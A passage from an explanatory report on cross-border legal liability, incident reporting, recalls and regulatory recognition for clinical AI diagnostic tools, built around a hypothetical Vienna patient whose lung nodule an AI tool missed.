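| Variant and defendant | Likely court | Likely law | Enforcement | What is open to argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Boston clinic | Boston; also Vienna for the contract claim if the clinic sought Austrian patients | Massachusetts | Simple after a Boston judgment, doubtful after a Vienna one | Where the damage occurred; whether any of the service reached her in Austria |
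| (b) Vienna hospital | Vienna | Austrian | Simple | Very little |
| (b) Boston clinic | Boston; Vienna only on special grounds, such as assets there | Austrian in a Vienna court; Massachusetts or Austrian in a Boston court | As in (a) | Jurisdiction in Vienna; dismissal and choice of law in Boston |
| (b) Manufacturer | Its home state or Massachusetts | Probably American | Simple after a judgment where it has assets | The gap in Article 5, if a Vienna court hears the case |
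| (c) Vienna doctor | Vienna | Austrian | Simple | Very little |
| (c) Manufacturer | Its home state, or Vienna if Austrian rules allow | Austrian in a Vienna court; disputed in an American one | Depends on where it has assets | Dismissal under *Piper*; whether it acted in Vienna by supplying the tool there |
| (d) App operator | Vienna, if the app targets Austria | Austrian consumer protections | Simple if it has assets in the EU; otherwise uncertain | Whether it targeted Austria; arbitration if she sues in the US |

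In (d), a clear legal right may be worth nothing if the operator has disappeared.

### Experts, software logs, costs and time limits

A court that applies another country's law usually needs a lawyer from that country to explain it. Clarke's expert wrote two reports on Polish law. Shortly before trial, the insurer argued that English law should apply by default because Clarke's claim had not set out the Polish rules. The judge let her correct the omission. A patient with less experienced lawyers or a stricter judge could lose important arguments this way.

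She may also need a medical expert who knows local practice. Deka Chambers' *PI Focus* (2023) discusses whether a patient who had surgery in Poland needs a report from a Polish surgeon. Clarke relied on a British surgeon's report, which the judge accepted because the contract promised British standards and the failures would have been unacceptable anywhere. A missed nodule is rarely such a clear failure, so the woman from Vienna would be wise to find a radiologist who can explain how careful colleagues in Boston read scans and use these tools.

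Software logs could be the hardest evidence to get. Clarke received little or no disclosure from the defendants, and the court never saw her consent form. American courts generally give claimants wide access to documents, which is a good reason to sue there. If the woman sues in Vienna instead, a US federal law, section 1782, lets her ask a court in Massachusetts to order the clinic to produce evidence for the Austrian case, though the judge can refuse. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that this law doesn't cover private commercial arbitration abroad, so an arbitration clause could also keep her from getting the logs.

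The financial risks differ too. In Austria, the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs according to a fixed tariff. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and lawyers often take injury cases for a share of any compensation. That removes much of the patient's risk, but a lawyer may turn down a case with modest damages and expensive experts.

Under Rome II, the law that governs the claim usually also sets the time limit, so the deadline is uncertain when the parties disagree about which law applies. Massachusetts generally gives a patient three years to bring a malpractice claim from when she knew or should have known of the harm, but no more than seven years from the mistake. Austria generally allows three years from when she knows of the harm and who caused it. Her lawyer should work to the earliest deadline that could apply.

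Even a claim that starts on time can take years. Clarke got her judgment seven years after her surgery. The same surgeon operated on Denise Mann in September 2013, and the court did not give judgment on damages until 2023, in a claim by the executor of her estate (Deka Chambers, *The Dekagram*, 2023). Before suing, a patient should find out who insures the clinic and up to what amount.

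## Why do safety warnings fail to cross borders?

Safety warnings about clinical AI can fail to cross borders because the evidence of a mistake and the tool that made it are in different countries. In the Vienna case, Austrian doctors find the cancer a year after the scan, while the manufacturer is in the United States. Before a warning can protect others, someone has to notice the missed nodule, link it to the tool and report it. The manufacturer then has to investigate, regulators may have to act, and someone has to tell the tool's users and the patients whose scans it misread.

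### Noticing the miss and reporting it

A nodule finder gives no sign when it misses a nodule, so a doctor finds the mistake only by comparing a later scan with the first one. In variant (a), where the woman travels to Boston, she has her later scan at home, and the Boston clinic may never learn that its reading was wrong. In variant (b), the Vienna hospital has both scans but may not know that Boston used AI. Only the Boston clinic can look up which version of the tool it ran and whether the tool marked the nodule.

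*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an American report in which someone did connect a wrong result to the product that gave it. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which assesses the heart's arteries, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the first result was wrong. The company investigated and traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. If the patient had flown home before the scan, a hospital in another country would have found the error and might not have known whom to tell.

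American law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days, or within five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals and clinics must report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report events abroad that involve a device they sell in the United States. That would include a missed nodule in Vienna, but only once the manufacturer hears about it, and American law doesn't require the Vienna hospital to tell anyone.

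The EU's device regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. But this duty covers only devices available on the EU market. In (b), the Boston clinic's tool is not on that market, so its manufacturer probably doesn't have to report incidents in Austria. Manufacturers therefore have to report more about a tool that has European approval than about one that lacks it.

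Even with a CE-marked tool, it can be unclear where an incident occurred. If a radiologist in Munich using the tool misses a nodule on a scan from Vienna, the tool failed in Germany but the harm occurred in Austria. A cautious manufacturer would report the incident to both countries.

### What American reports leave out

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices with 510(k) clearance. They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product code, in which the four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, the reports are very concentrated. Two devices that don't read scans, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter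 with a phone app, account for 594 of them.

These two products aren't necessarily the worst. As Babic and colleagues point out, their manufacturers may just report more diligently. MAUDE also doesn't show how often people use a device, so a hundred reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million. Nor does a low number of reports prove that a device is safe. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

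The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports on AI devices and from 90.1% of reports on devices in general, so the AI reports were only somewhat worse. The location field asks for the type of place, such as a hospital or a home, so even a complete entry would not identify a country. Elsewhere on the form, manufacturers can mark a report as coming from abroad, but this would not reveal that a patient in Boston had come from Vienna. In 73% of the AI reports, compared with 43% for devices in general, it was unclear whether a health professional had reported the event.

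A more basic problem is that each report has to describe a death, an injury or a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a badly calibrated tool that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly wrong, so the failure becomes obvious only when someone looks at all 100 patients together. Likewise, if a nodule finder performs worse on scans from Austria, each missed nodule can look like an occasional miss that any tool would make.

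Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes in a tool's training data or conditions of use. That would help when a company knowingly enters a new market, but less in variant (b), where the manufacturer may not know that the Boston clinic reads Austrian scans. EU law already requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, but they first have to detect the rise.

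Grouping events into a single report can also hide them. The FDA announced in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a BMJ study that found the agency still allowed summary reports through exemptions it never made public. Of these reports, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The study covered medical devices in general, so it doesn't show how many of the missing events involved AI.

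### Why the overall figures barely move

A manufacturer can miss the problem even if it learns about every missed nodule. Suppose 2% of a tool's uses are on foreign patients, and nodules are equally common among foreign and local patients. The tool finds 90% of nodules in local patients but only 70% in foreign ones, for instance because their scans come from unfamiliar machines. Its overall sensitivity is

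0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 70% = 89.6%.

Among 10,000 patients with nodules, the tool now misses 1,040 instead of 1,000. A company would probably attribute such a small increase to chance, but a foreign patient's risk of a missed nodule has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

The company could find the problem more easily by analysing foreign patients separately. With conventional statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), it would need about 45,000 confirmed nodules to detect the fall from 90% to 89.6% across all patients, but only about 25 from foreign patients to detect the fall from 90% to 70%. A collection of 1,250 nodules would include that many, but the company could identify them only if someone had recorded where each scan came from. Recording the scanner and its software version would be even better, since they often matter more than the country.

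A clinic with many foreign patients might notice the problem before the manufacturer does. If half of the clinic's scans came from Vienna, the tool's overall sensitivity there would be 80%. But to measure this, the clinic would need to know which patients turned out to have nodules, and that information is in Vienna.

### The same devices in American and European records

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared American and European safety records for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. The American records came from MAUDE, and the European ones were field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a safety problem and its correction. The researchers collected these notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, including Germany, Switzerland and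 the UK but not Austria, and found 179 different notices about the 903 devices.

| Where the device had a safety signal | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

The table implies that 41 devices had European notices, although the paper's text gives 39. Of the 77 devices with a signal in at least one source, only 16 (21%) had signals in both. Someone who checked only MAUDE would have missed 25 devices with European notices.

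This low overlap does not prove that warnings failed to cross the Atlantic. The study started from an American list of devices, some of which may never have been sold in Europe. MAUDE also contains reports of individual events, including some that the device didn't cause, while a manufacturer issues a field safety notice only when it decides to correct something. A device can therefore have many American reports and never need a European notice. The search also relied on manufacturer and device names, so it could have missed products sold under another name in Europe.

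The overlap is also much higher than chance would produce. If American and European signals were unrelated, only about two devices would appear in both sources. To measure how often warnings fail to cross borders, researchers would need to identify devices sold in both markets with the same fault and check whether users in both were told.

Ren and colleagues also estimated how each kind of signal related to the hazard of recall, which is roughly the rate at which devices not yet recalled are recalled. Devices with European notices alone had 4.28 times the hazard of devices with no signal, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, was 1.01 to 13.10. For devices with signals in both sources, the ratio was 2.77 (0.87 to 14.28). Missing information about clinical studies had a smaller association, with a ratio of 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52). The clearest result was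 for products that combine software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the hazard of standalone software (1.92 to 10.66).

The intervals are wide because only 43 of the devices had a recall. The researchers treated a factor as raising the hazard if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, so some of their positive findings have intervals that include the possibility of no effect. They also estimated a 48.8% chance of recall within a year for a typical device with no clinical study and a European notice about a problem with its use. The interval for that estimate runs from 9.8% to 98.3%, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about its own device.

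A European notice and an American recall may also announce the same correction, in which case an association between them is expected. The study didn't record whether a device's signal came before its recall, so it can't show that European notices would have warned American users early. Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no signal in either source.

Problems with how people used a device were also linked to a higher hazard (hazard ratio 3.33, 0.97 to 10.71). Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings that differ from the original ones. If the Boston clinic runs its tool on an Austrian scan that the instructions don't cover, the manufacturer might record a missed nodule as user error. That could be fair, but it could also delay the discovery that the tool performs poorly on that type of scan.

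### Counting recalls

An American recall can leave a product in use, and for software it is often an update or a warning to users. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%), compared with 43 of 903 (4.8%) in Ren's study.

The two studies used different device lists and dates. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from Windecker and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) and followed devices until 31 August 2024. Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in the second half of November 2024, using a list with 47 more devices. These differences may not explain all 17 extra recalled devices, and the two teams may also have matched recall records to devices differently.

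Lee and colleagues also counted recall events, with one event for each device that a recall covered. A device could be recalled more than once, and the 60 devices had 182 events between them, while Ren's study followed each device only until its first recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 113 recalls of 40 devices among 691 that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. That is 5.8% of the devices, a share between those in the other two studies.

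Of Lee's 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of AI devices recalled early. Many of the devices were also too new to have had a late recall. But an estimate that adjusts for different follow-up times shows a similar pattern, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

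If the Vienna hospital checks for recalls only when it signs the contract to send scans to Boston, it will miss any that come later. In Ren's study, half of the recalled devices had been approved more than 458 days (about 15 months) before the recall. Some corrections also take a long time. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

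Few recalls seem to result from the discovery that a tool works badly on a new group of patients. Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of their 113 recalls to software issues, including lost scans, flipped images and a program that could bring up the wrong patient. They give an example for each of the 40 devices, and only one describes low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment and was not attributed to a faulty chemical or physical part.

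### How regulators tell each other

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from the United States, the EU and several other places. It runs an exchange in which one regulator can alert others to a serious concern before it has led to a recall. IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025) sets out the rules for this exchange. In one of its examples, which resembles the Vienna case, an HIV test used around the world gives false negative results that its built-in control doesn't detect.

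However, regulators should not use the exchange for a single incident unless it has clear implications for public health, so one missed nodule in Vienna would not normally qualify. A regulator can report a trend if the problem threatens public health and is significantly more frequent than the manufacturer's records or similar devices would suggest. But it may not detect the trend in its national figures if the problem is confined to 2% of patients.

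Only regulators on the IMDRF's management committee can take part in its exchange of reports. A regulator emails a confidential report only to regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, and the recipient needs the sender's permission to contact the manufacturer. These limits let regulators discuss unconfirmed suspicions, but they also prevent hospitals from reading the reports. The Austrian regulator could know about a suspected fault in the Boston tool and still need the sender's permission to warn the Vienna hospital.

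The IMDRF also publishes shared codes for device problems, with 27 main categories. Ren and colleagues could combine American and European data because a public conversion table links the FDA's codes to the IMDRF's. Two of the researchers still had to read and code the European notices themselves. There are separate codes for problems with software, output and use, but no main category for a tool that performs worse on a new population. One regulator could correctly file such a failure under output and another under use.

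### Device identifiers and Eudamed

A unique device identifier (UDI) is a code that identifies a device's model and production details, which for software can include the version. Under the European Union's device regulation, these codes are meant to improve incident reports and help manufacturers direct corrections to the right devices. The IMDRF's exchange form has a field for the UDI and another for the product's names in other countries, so a regulator could recognise a tool that has a different name in its own country.

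Identifiers help only if people record them. A radiology report with the tool's UDI would let the Vienna hospital search for safety notices without asking Boston. But manufacturers may assign different codes to the American and European versions of a product, so a search for one code could miss a notice about a fault that affects both versions. RAPS's *MDCG* describes a call by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group for better standardisation of the codes that manufacturers and distributors enter in Eudamed, the EU's device database.

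Eudamed has six modules. HPRA's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from Ireland's regulator, explains that four of them became mandatory on 28 May 2026. These four cover companies, devices and their identifiers, certificates, and market surveillance. The registration deadline for devices already on the market was 28 November 2026. BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), from the Austrian regulator, adds that only authorities use the market surveillance module.

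A Vienna doctor can therefore check a tool by looking it up in Eudamed. If a product still on sale in the EU is missing, she should ask why. An old device's absence may be harmless, because manufacturers generally don't have to register one if they had no units left to sell when the rules took effect, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

The module for incident reports and field safety notices is not in use yet, so manufacturers report incidents through each country's own system. BIVDA, a British trade association for makers of diagnostic tests, notes that under the official timeline the module becomes mandatory in the second quarter of 2027, with no voluntary use before then. The European Commission explains that each module becomes mandatory six months after an official notice that it works. To keep to the timeline, the Commission would have to publish that notice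 by the end of December 2026.

Once the module is running, it should help with an incident that involves both Munich and Vienna, because German and Austrian authorities will be able to see the same report. It will help less with an incident that involves Boston, because EU law allows the Commission to give foreign regulators access to Eudamed only under a reciprocal arrangement that protects confidential and personal data. A tool that was never on the EU market, such as the one in variant (b), may not appear in the database.

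Companies have to report more about medicines than about clinical AI. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *EudraVigilance*, a company with an authorised medicine must send suspected serious reactions to one European database, whether they occur inside or outside the European Economic Area. If a patient from Vienna had a serious reaction to the medicine in Boston, the company would have to report it in Europe once it knew. No equivalent system collects every mistake that a CE-marked AI tool for finding nodules makes abroad.

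### Sending the scan back

To find out why the tool missed the nodule, the manufacturer needs the original images and preferably the later scan that revealed the cancer. In variant (a), the first scan is in Boston and the second in Vienna. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, explains that EU law gives health data special protection and that other countries' laws treat them similarly. He adds that storing data for AI in several countries creates compliance problems, and that many companies are unsure of their obligations.

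Data protection law rarely makes an investigation impossible. EU law allows hospitals to use health data to keep medical devices safe if a suitable national or EU law provides for it. Sending the data to the United States requires a separate legal basis, such as the manufacturer's certification under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework or a contract with standard clauses approved by the Commission. A hospital that has never dealt with the manufacturer may need weeks to arrange this for one patient and may decide the effort isn't worthwhile.

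Removing the woman's name and date of birth makes the transfer easier, but it can damage the evidence. Medical image files contain a header with details about the patient and the scanner. If the hospital's software deletes the whole header, the manufacturer loses the scanner model, the software version and the slice thickness, which it might need to explain the failure. The hospital should keep those fields and remove only the ones that could identify her.

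It could also keep the scans in Vienna and have the manufacturer provide a test copy of the tool. The hospital would run the copy on old scans, as in a local validation, and send back the scores, the confirmed diagnoses and the scanner details, but no images.

The transfer from Boston is simpler in one respect, because American privacy law lets a clinic give patient information to a manufacturer without the patient's permission for safety purposes, including to locate people affected by a recall. But the clinic can share only what it has kept. If its contract with Vienna required it to delete the images after each reading, the deletion protected patients' privacy but also destroyed the clinic's record of what the tool analyzed.

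### Who tells the patient after a foreign recall?

When a manufacturer fixes a nodule finder with an update, it protects future patients but does nothing for those whose scans the tool has already misread. To help them, someone has to identify the scans the faulty version analysed, have them read again and contact the patients whose results change.

A recall notice normally goes to the manufacturer's customers, and the manufacturer often doesn't know who those customers' patients are. How the notice then reaches a patient depends on how she encountered the tool.

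| Variant | Who receives the notice | Who can best tell the patient | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She travelled to Boston | The Boston clinic | The clinic, preferably with her doctor in Vienna | It has an old address, or stops following foreign patients after they leave |
| (b) Vienna sent her scan to Boston | The Boston clinic | The Vienna hospital | The clinic fixes its software and never tells the hospital |
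| (c) Her Vienna doctor used the tool online | The doctor | The doctor | She has closed her account, or hid her location when she opened it |
| (d) She used a consumer app | The patient, if the operator sends a message | The operator | She has deleted the app, or the operator has disappeared |

Austrian regulators may not be able to fill the gap. EU law requires a manufacturer to report a correction it makes abroad if the same device is lawfully on sale in the EU, unless the reason for the correction applies only to the device sold abroad. This duty would cover a fault in a nodule finder with a CE mark, but the Boston tool has none, so it could be recalled in the United States without any notice in Austria.

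The woman can't easily check for herself either. EU law requires that patients with an implant be given information that identifies it and warns of any health risks. Patients whose scans go through diagnostic software have no similar right under the device regulation. If nobody told her that Boston used AI, she has no reason to look for a recall, and without the tool's name and version she wouldn't know which recall applied to her.

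In (b), the Vienna hospital is the natural party to contact her, because it arranged the reading, has her current address and can offer her another scan. Its contract with the Boston clinic should require the clinic to pass on any recall or safety notice within a few days and to list the affected scans by the hospital's own reference numbers. The hospital could then identify every affected patient without the clinic having to keep patients' names.

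To avoid alarming all of those patients, the hospital can have the scans reread first and then call the people whose results have changed, unless the fault is so serious that waiting would be dangerous. A radiologist in Vienna can reread a few dozen scans without the American tool, which still has no CE mark.

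## How do countries recognise one another's device approvals?

Regulators can use one another's work on medical devices in several ways, most of which do not involve accepting a foreign approval. Two countries may share only a technical standard or an inspection of the manufacturer, or one may let the other's approval replace its own review. Britain already accepts devices with a CE mark and plans a shorter review for clinical AI approved in the United States, Canada or Australia. The EU has no such route for American devices, so the tool in the Vienna case would still need a CE mark.

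### How much judgement a regulator hands over

The table starts with the arrangement that leaves the most judgement to the importing country.

| Arrangement | What the importing country accepts | What it still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | A common technical yardstick | Whether the device meets it and may go on sale | ISO 13485, on quality management |
| Shared audits | An inspection of the manufacturer | Whether the device may go on sale | The Medical Device Single Audit Program |
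| Reliance | Another regulator's assessment, as evidence | Whether the device may go on sale, after a shorter review | Singapore |
| One-sided recognition | Another regulator's approval | Conditions such as registration and monitoring | CE-marked devices in Britain |
| Mutual recognition | Each other's certificates, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | The EU and Switzerland until 2021 |

ISO 13485 describes how a manufacturer should manage design, production and complaints. The FDA revised its own quality rules to follow it in February 2026, so a company can now use much the same quality system for America and Europe. But the standard doesn't specify how well a device should perform, such as how many nodules a detection program should find.

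Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). A manufacturer hires an auditing company that these regulators have authorised, and the auditors check the manufacturer's quality system against ISO 13485 and the extra rules of each member country where it sells its devices. They return every year and repeat the full audit every three years. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate for all but its lowest-risk devices, and the FDA can accept the audit report in place of a routine inspection.

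The auditors might ask an AI company how it tests updates and who investigates complaints about missed nodules. They don't test the tool on scans themselves, so a well-run company can pass the audit and still sell a tool that works badly on a particular scanner. Each country still decides for itself whether to approve the product.

Reliance goes further because the regulator uses another regulator's judgement of the device itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) stresses in its guidance on good reliance practices that the relying regulator remains responsible for its own decision. A regulator that admits a faulty tool therefore can't excuse itself by pointing to the FDA's decision.

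### When mutual recognition leaves the rules apart

Many mutual recognition agreements cover only who may test a device against the importing country's rules. The two countries' rules stay different, so under these agreements approval in one country does not by itself allow a device to be sold in the other.

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Its section on devices would have let American bodies assess certain products against EU law, and European bodies review certain 510(k) applications for the FDA. A manufacturer would still have needed both approvals, but could have used an assessor closer to home. The section never came into full operation. Even if it had, the American nodule finder would have needed an assessment against EU law, perhaps by an American body.

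An agreement between countries can replace the second approval only if they accept each other's rules as equivalent or apply the same rules. Norway applies the EU's device regulation, so a CE mark is as valid there as in the EU. In return, Norway had to give up the freedom to write its own device law.

### Britain and the CE mark

When Britain left the EU, it created its own mark, UKCA, but continued to accept the EU's CE mark. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in Britain carry a CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often hospitals use each device, but ending recognition quickly would still have risked shortages.

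Britain's recognition of CE-marked medical devices has time limits, which the government plans to remove. On 21 October 2026 it announced that devices that comply with the current EU regulations may stay on the British market indefinitely, without a British review before sale. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the change still needs legislation, which the government hopes to have in place before 30 June 2028. Manufacturers must still register their devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), monitor them under British rules and, if they are based abroad, appoint a responsible person in the UK.

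Of 1,056 responses to the consultation on this plan, 608 supported it for all the devices in question and 335 opposed it. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition. The objections included doubts about safety oversight and about who would be accountable if no British body had reviewed a device.

Another 102 respondents preferred to recognise a CE mark only when Britain puts the device in the same risk class as the EU or a lower one. Otherwise, a device in a higher British class would not get the closer scrutiny that British law requires. This is probably a small problem for AI currently, because Britain's older rules often put software in a lower class than the EU does.

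Great Britain accepts the EU's CE mark, but the EU doesn't accept Britain's UKCA mark. A company with only a UKCA mark can't sell its nodule-detection software in Austria, or in Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies.

### British routes for American, Canadian and Australian devices

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would let manufacturers use approvals from Australia, Canada and the United States. The MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) summarises three routes. An "approved body" is the British counterpart of a European notified body.

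| Route | Main devices | British review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk devices, except software | None; the manufacturer declares that it has a suitable quality system |
| 2 | Most other devices that are not software | An approved body confirms the foreign approval, the British risk class and compliance with British requirements, and reviews safety monitoring |
| 3 | Software above the lowest risk class, many 510(k) devices and the highest-risk laboratory tests | The Route 2 checks, plus others that depend on the product |

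The government calls all three routes "reliance", but Route 1 is closer to recognition, because no British body reviews the device. Routes 2 and 3 both end in a Certificate of International Reliance from an approved body, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

Britain had first planned to exclude most American clinical AI. Under the previous Conservative government, the MHRA's *Statement of policy intent* excluded software cleared through 510(k), the route in which the FDA compares a device with an earlier one. Nearly all American clinical AI has a 510(k) clearance. The policy would have admitted AI that came through the other American routes, after a review of the training and test data.

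The Labour government asked in late 2024 whether to add 510(k) software. Of 287 respondents, 169 said yes and 54 said no, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Businesses submitted more than half of all responses, and only two came from patient groups. Some objectors found the proposed conditions too strict, while others wanted more scrutiny, particularly of AI. In July 2025 the government decided to admit this software if its manufacturer could show "entire equivalence" to the earlier device.

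### What the British reviewer would check

Suppose the woman in the Vienna case lived in Bristol, and the American manufacturer wanted to sell its nodule finder to her hospital through Route 3. An approved body would first confirm the FDA clearance and the tool's British risk class. It would then review the manufacturer's monitoring plan and any safety data from the past five years. Many AI tools are too new to have five years of data, and existing data may leave out most missed nodules.

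Next, the approved body would check the comparison behind the 510(k). Apart from intended improvements, the tool and its predicate would have to match clinically, technically and biologically, or have no clinically significant differences. Biological equivalence matters little for software that never touches the patient. The technical test could be much harder to pass, because two nodule finders may do the same job with different algorithms and training data. Some respondents to the consultation expected few products to pass. The effect of the reversal on 510(k) software could therefore depend largely on how approved bodies interpret this test.

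The manufacturer would also have to show that no differences between the United States and Britain harm the tool's safety or efficacy. The MHRA's summary doesn't specify which differences count or what evidence is enough. If reviewers look only at differences between patients, a company might compare the age, sex and ethnicity of its American test group with British statistics. That comparison would miss failures caused by scanners and thresholds. Results from a few British hospitals that use different machines would be more convincing. The earlier policy included a review of training and test data, but the new summary doesn't mention one.

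Finally, the approved body would review any predetermined change control plan. An American plan might allow the company to retrain its tool every six months and release the new version if it does well on American scans. The FDA could reasonably accept that plan, but the same update might work worse in Bristol. The British reviewer could ask the company to add British scans to the test, and the company might then end up with separate versions for the two countries.

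Manufacturers can't use any of the routes with an approval that one of the three countries granted through reliance. If Australia admitted a tool because the FDA had cleared it, the manufacturer could not use the Australian approval in Britain. It would have to use the American one, so that at least one of the regulators Britain relies on has assessed the device itself.

If the nodule finder also had a CE mark, its manufacturer could skip these steps. Under the October plan, Britain would not check the tool for local differences, even if the notified body had seen no British scans. The government can defend treating the two approvals differently because EU device law is closer to British law than American law is, and a notified body does more than compare a tool with its predecessor. But scanners and patients can differ between Britain and the EU, as they can between Britain and the US.

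### Are the new routes law yet?

The regulations still appeared to be a draft at the start of December 2026. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says they are proposed for adoption in December and expected to take effect in June 2027. The MHRA also says it intends to open the reliance routes in 2027. A manufacturer can't yet use an FDA clearance to sell a tool in Britain. Recognising CE marks indefinitely needs separate legislation, but CE-marked devices can stay on sale under the existing time limits in the meantime.

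The rules for AI may change again soon after the routes open. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. It recommends staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI in real use, easy public access to information about AI devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

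The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the release *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). In the same release, the MHRA repeats its aim of making more use of foreign regulators' decisions, including the FDA's. That aim and a staged system both make sense, but they may be awkward to combine. A staged system would presumably limit how hospitals use a new tool until its results justify wider use. Someone would have to decide whether those limits also apply to a tool that arrives with full American clearance or a CE mark.

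Under Route 3, an approved body could perhaps attach limits to the certificate. This is harder for CE-marked tools because no British body reviews them before sale. Their limits might have to come from new law or from the hospitals that buy the tools. Continuous monitoring fits more easily with recognition, because Britain could admit a tool on foreign evidence and require the manufacturer to report how it performs on British scanners.

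Parliament is also considering a broader change through amendments to the government's Health Bill, which would support a future licensing system for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). Licensing devices directly might make it simpler for the MHRA to set conditions for tools approved abroad.

### How Switzerland lost its agreement

Switzerland had the stronger kind of mutual recognition with the EU. Both sides treated their device rules as equivalent, so one assessment was enough for both markets and manufacturers didn't need a representative in the other market. This worked only while the two sets of rules changed together.

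On 26 May 2021 the EU's new device regulation took full effect. Switzerland had rewritten its own law to match, but the EU refused to update their mutual recognition agreement without a broader deal on relations between the two, and the Swiss government ended talks on that deal the same day. Although their devices were no less safe than before, Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, and the EU stopped accepting new certificates from Switzerland's only notified body. The industry association Swiss Medtech estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million francs a year afterwards.

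Switzerland continued to accept CE certificates unilaterally, so its hospitals could still buy European devices. But it also began requiring foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative, and the industry warned that some small suppliers would not find the market worth the effort. Recognising a certificate therefore doesn't guarantee supply if other requirements are too burdensome.

The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, also lost its place in the EU's shared system for monitoring devices. A Zurich hospital could keep using a CE-marked nodule finder, but Swissmedic had less access to European information about the tool's faults. Britain has similarly chosen to recognise European approvals while outside the European system.

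In November 2022 the Swiss parliament adopted a motion instructing the government to change the law so that Switzerland can accept devices approved outside Europe, particularly by the FDA. In late 2025, FDA clearance alone was still not enough to sell a device there. In December 2024 Swiss and EU negotiators finished work on a package of agreements that would restore mutual recognition for devices. Both sides must ratify the package, and Swiss voters may make the final decision.

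If the American route opens, hospitals in Zurich could use tools that hospitals in Vienna can't buy, and researchers could compare the results in two neighbouring countries with similar medicine. A Zurich hospital still could not use such a tool to read scans for Vienna, because EU law would require a CE mark for that service. The two Swiss plans may also conflict, because the old agreement depended on Swiss and EU rules being equivalent, which would be harder to maintain if Switzerland accepted FDA clearances.

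### What the EU reform would change

The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 is mainly meant to make European assessments quicker and cheaper. In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino lists lower risk classes for some devices, an end to the fixed five-year recertification cycle, new routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timetables from notified bodies.

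The proposal would give the EU more scope to cooperate with foreign regulators and rely on their work, for example through shared audits, but FDA clearance alone would not let a device on to the EU market. An American manufacturer might avoid a duplicate inspection but would still need a notified body to assess its nodule finder.

Even these changes are some way off, because Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a final text. The Vienna hospital should plan its contracts around the current rules.

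### Countries with small regulators

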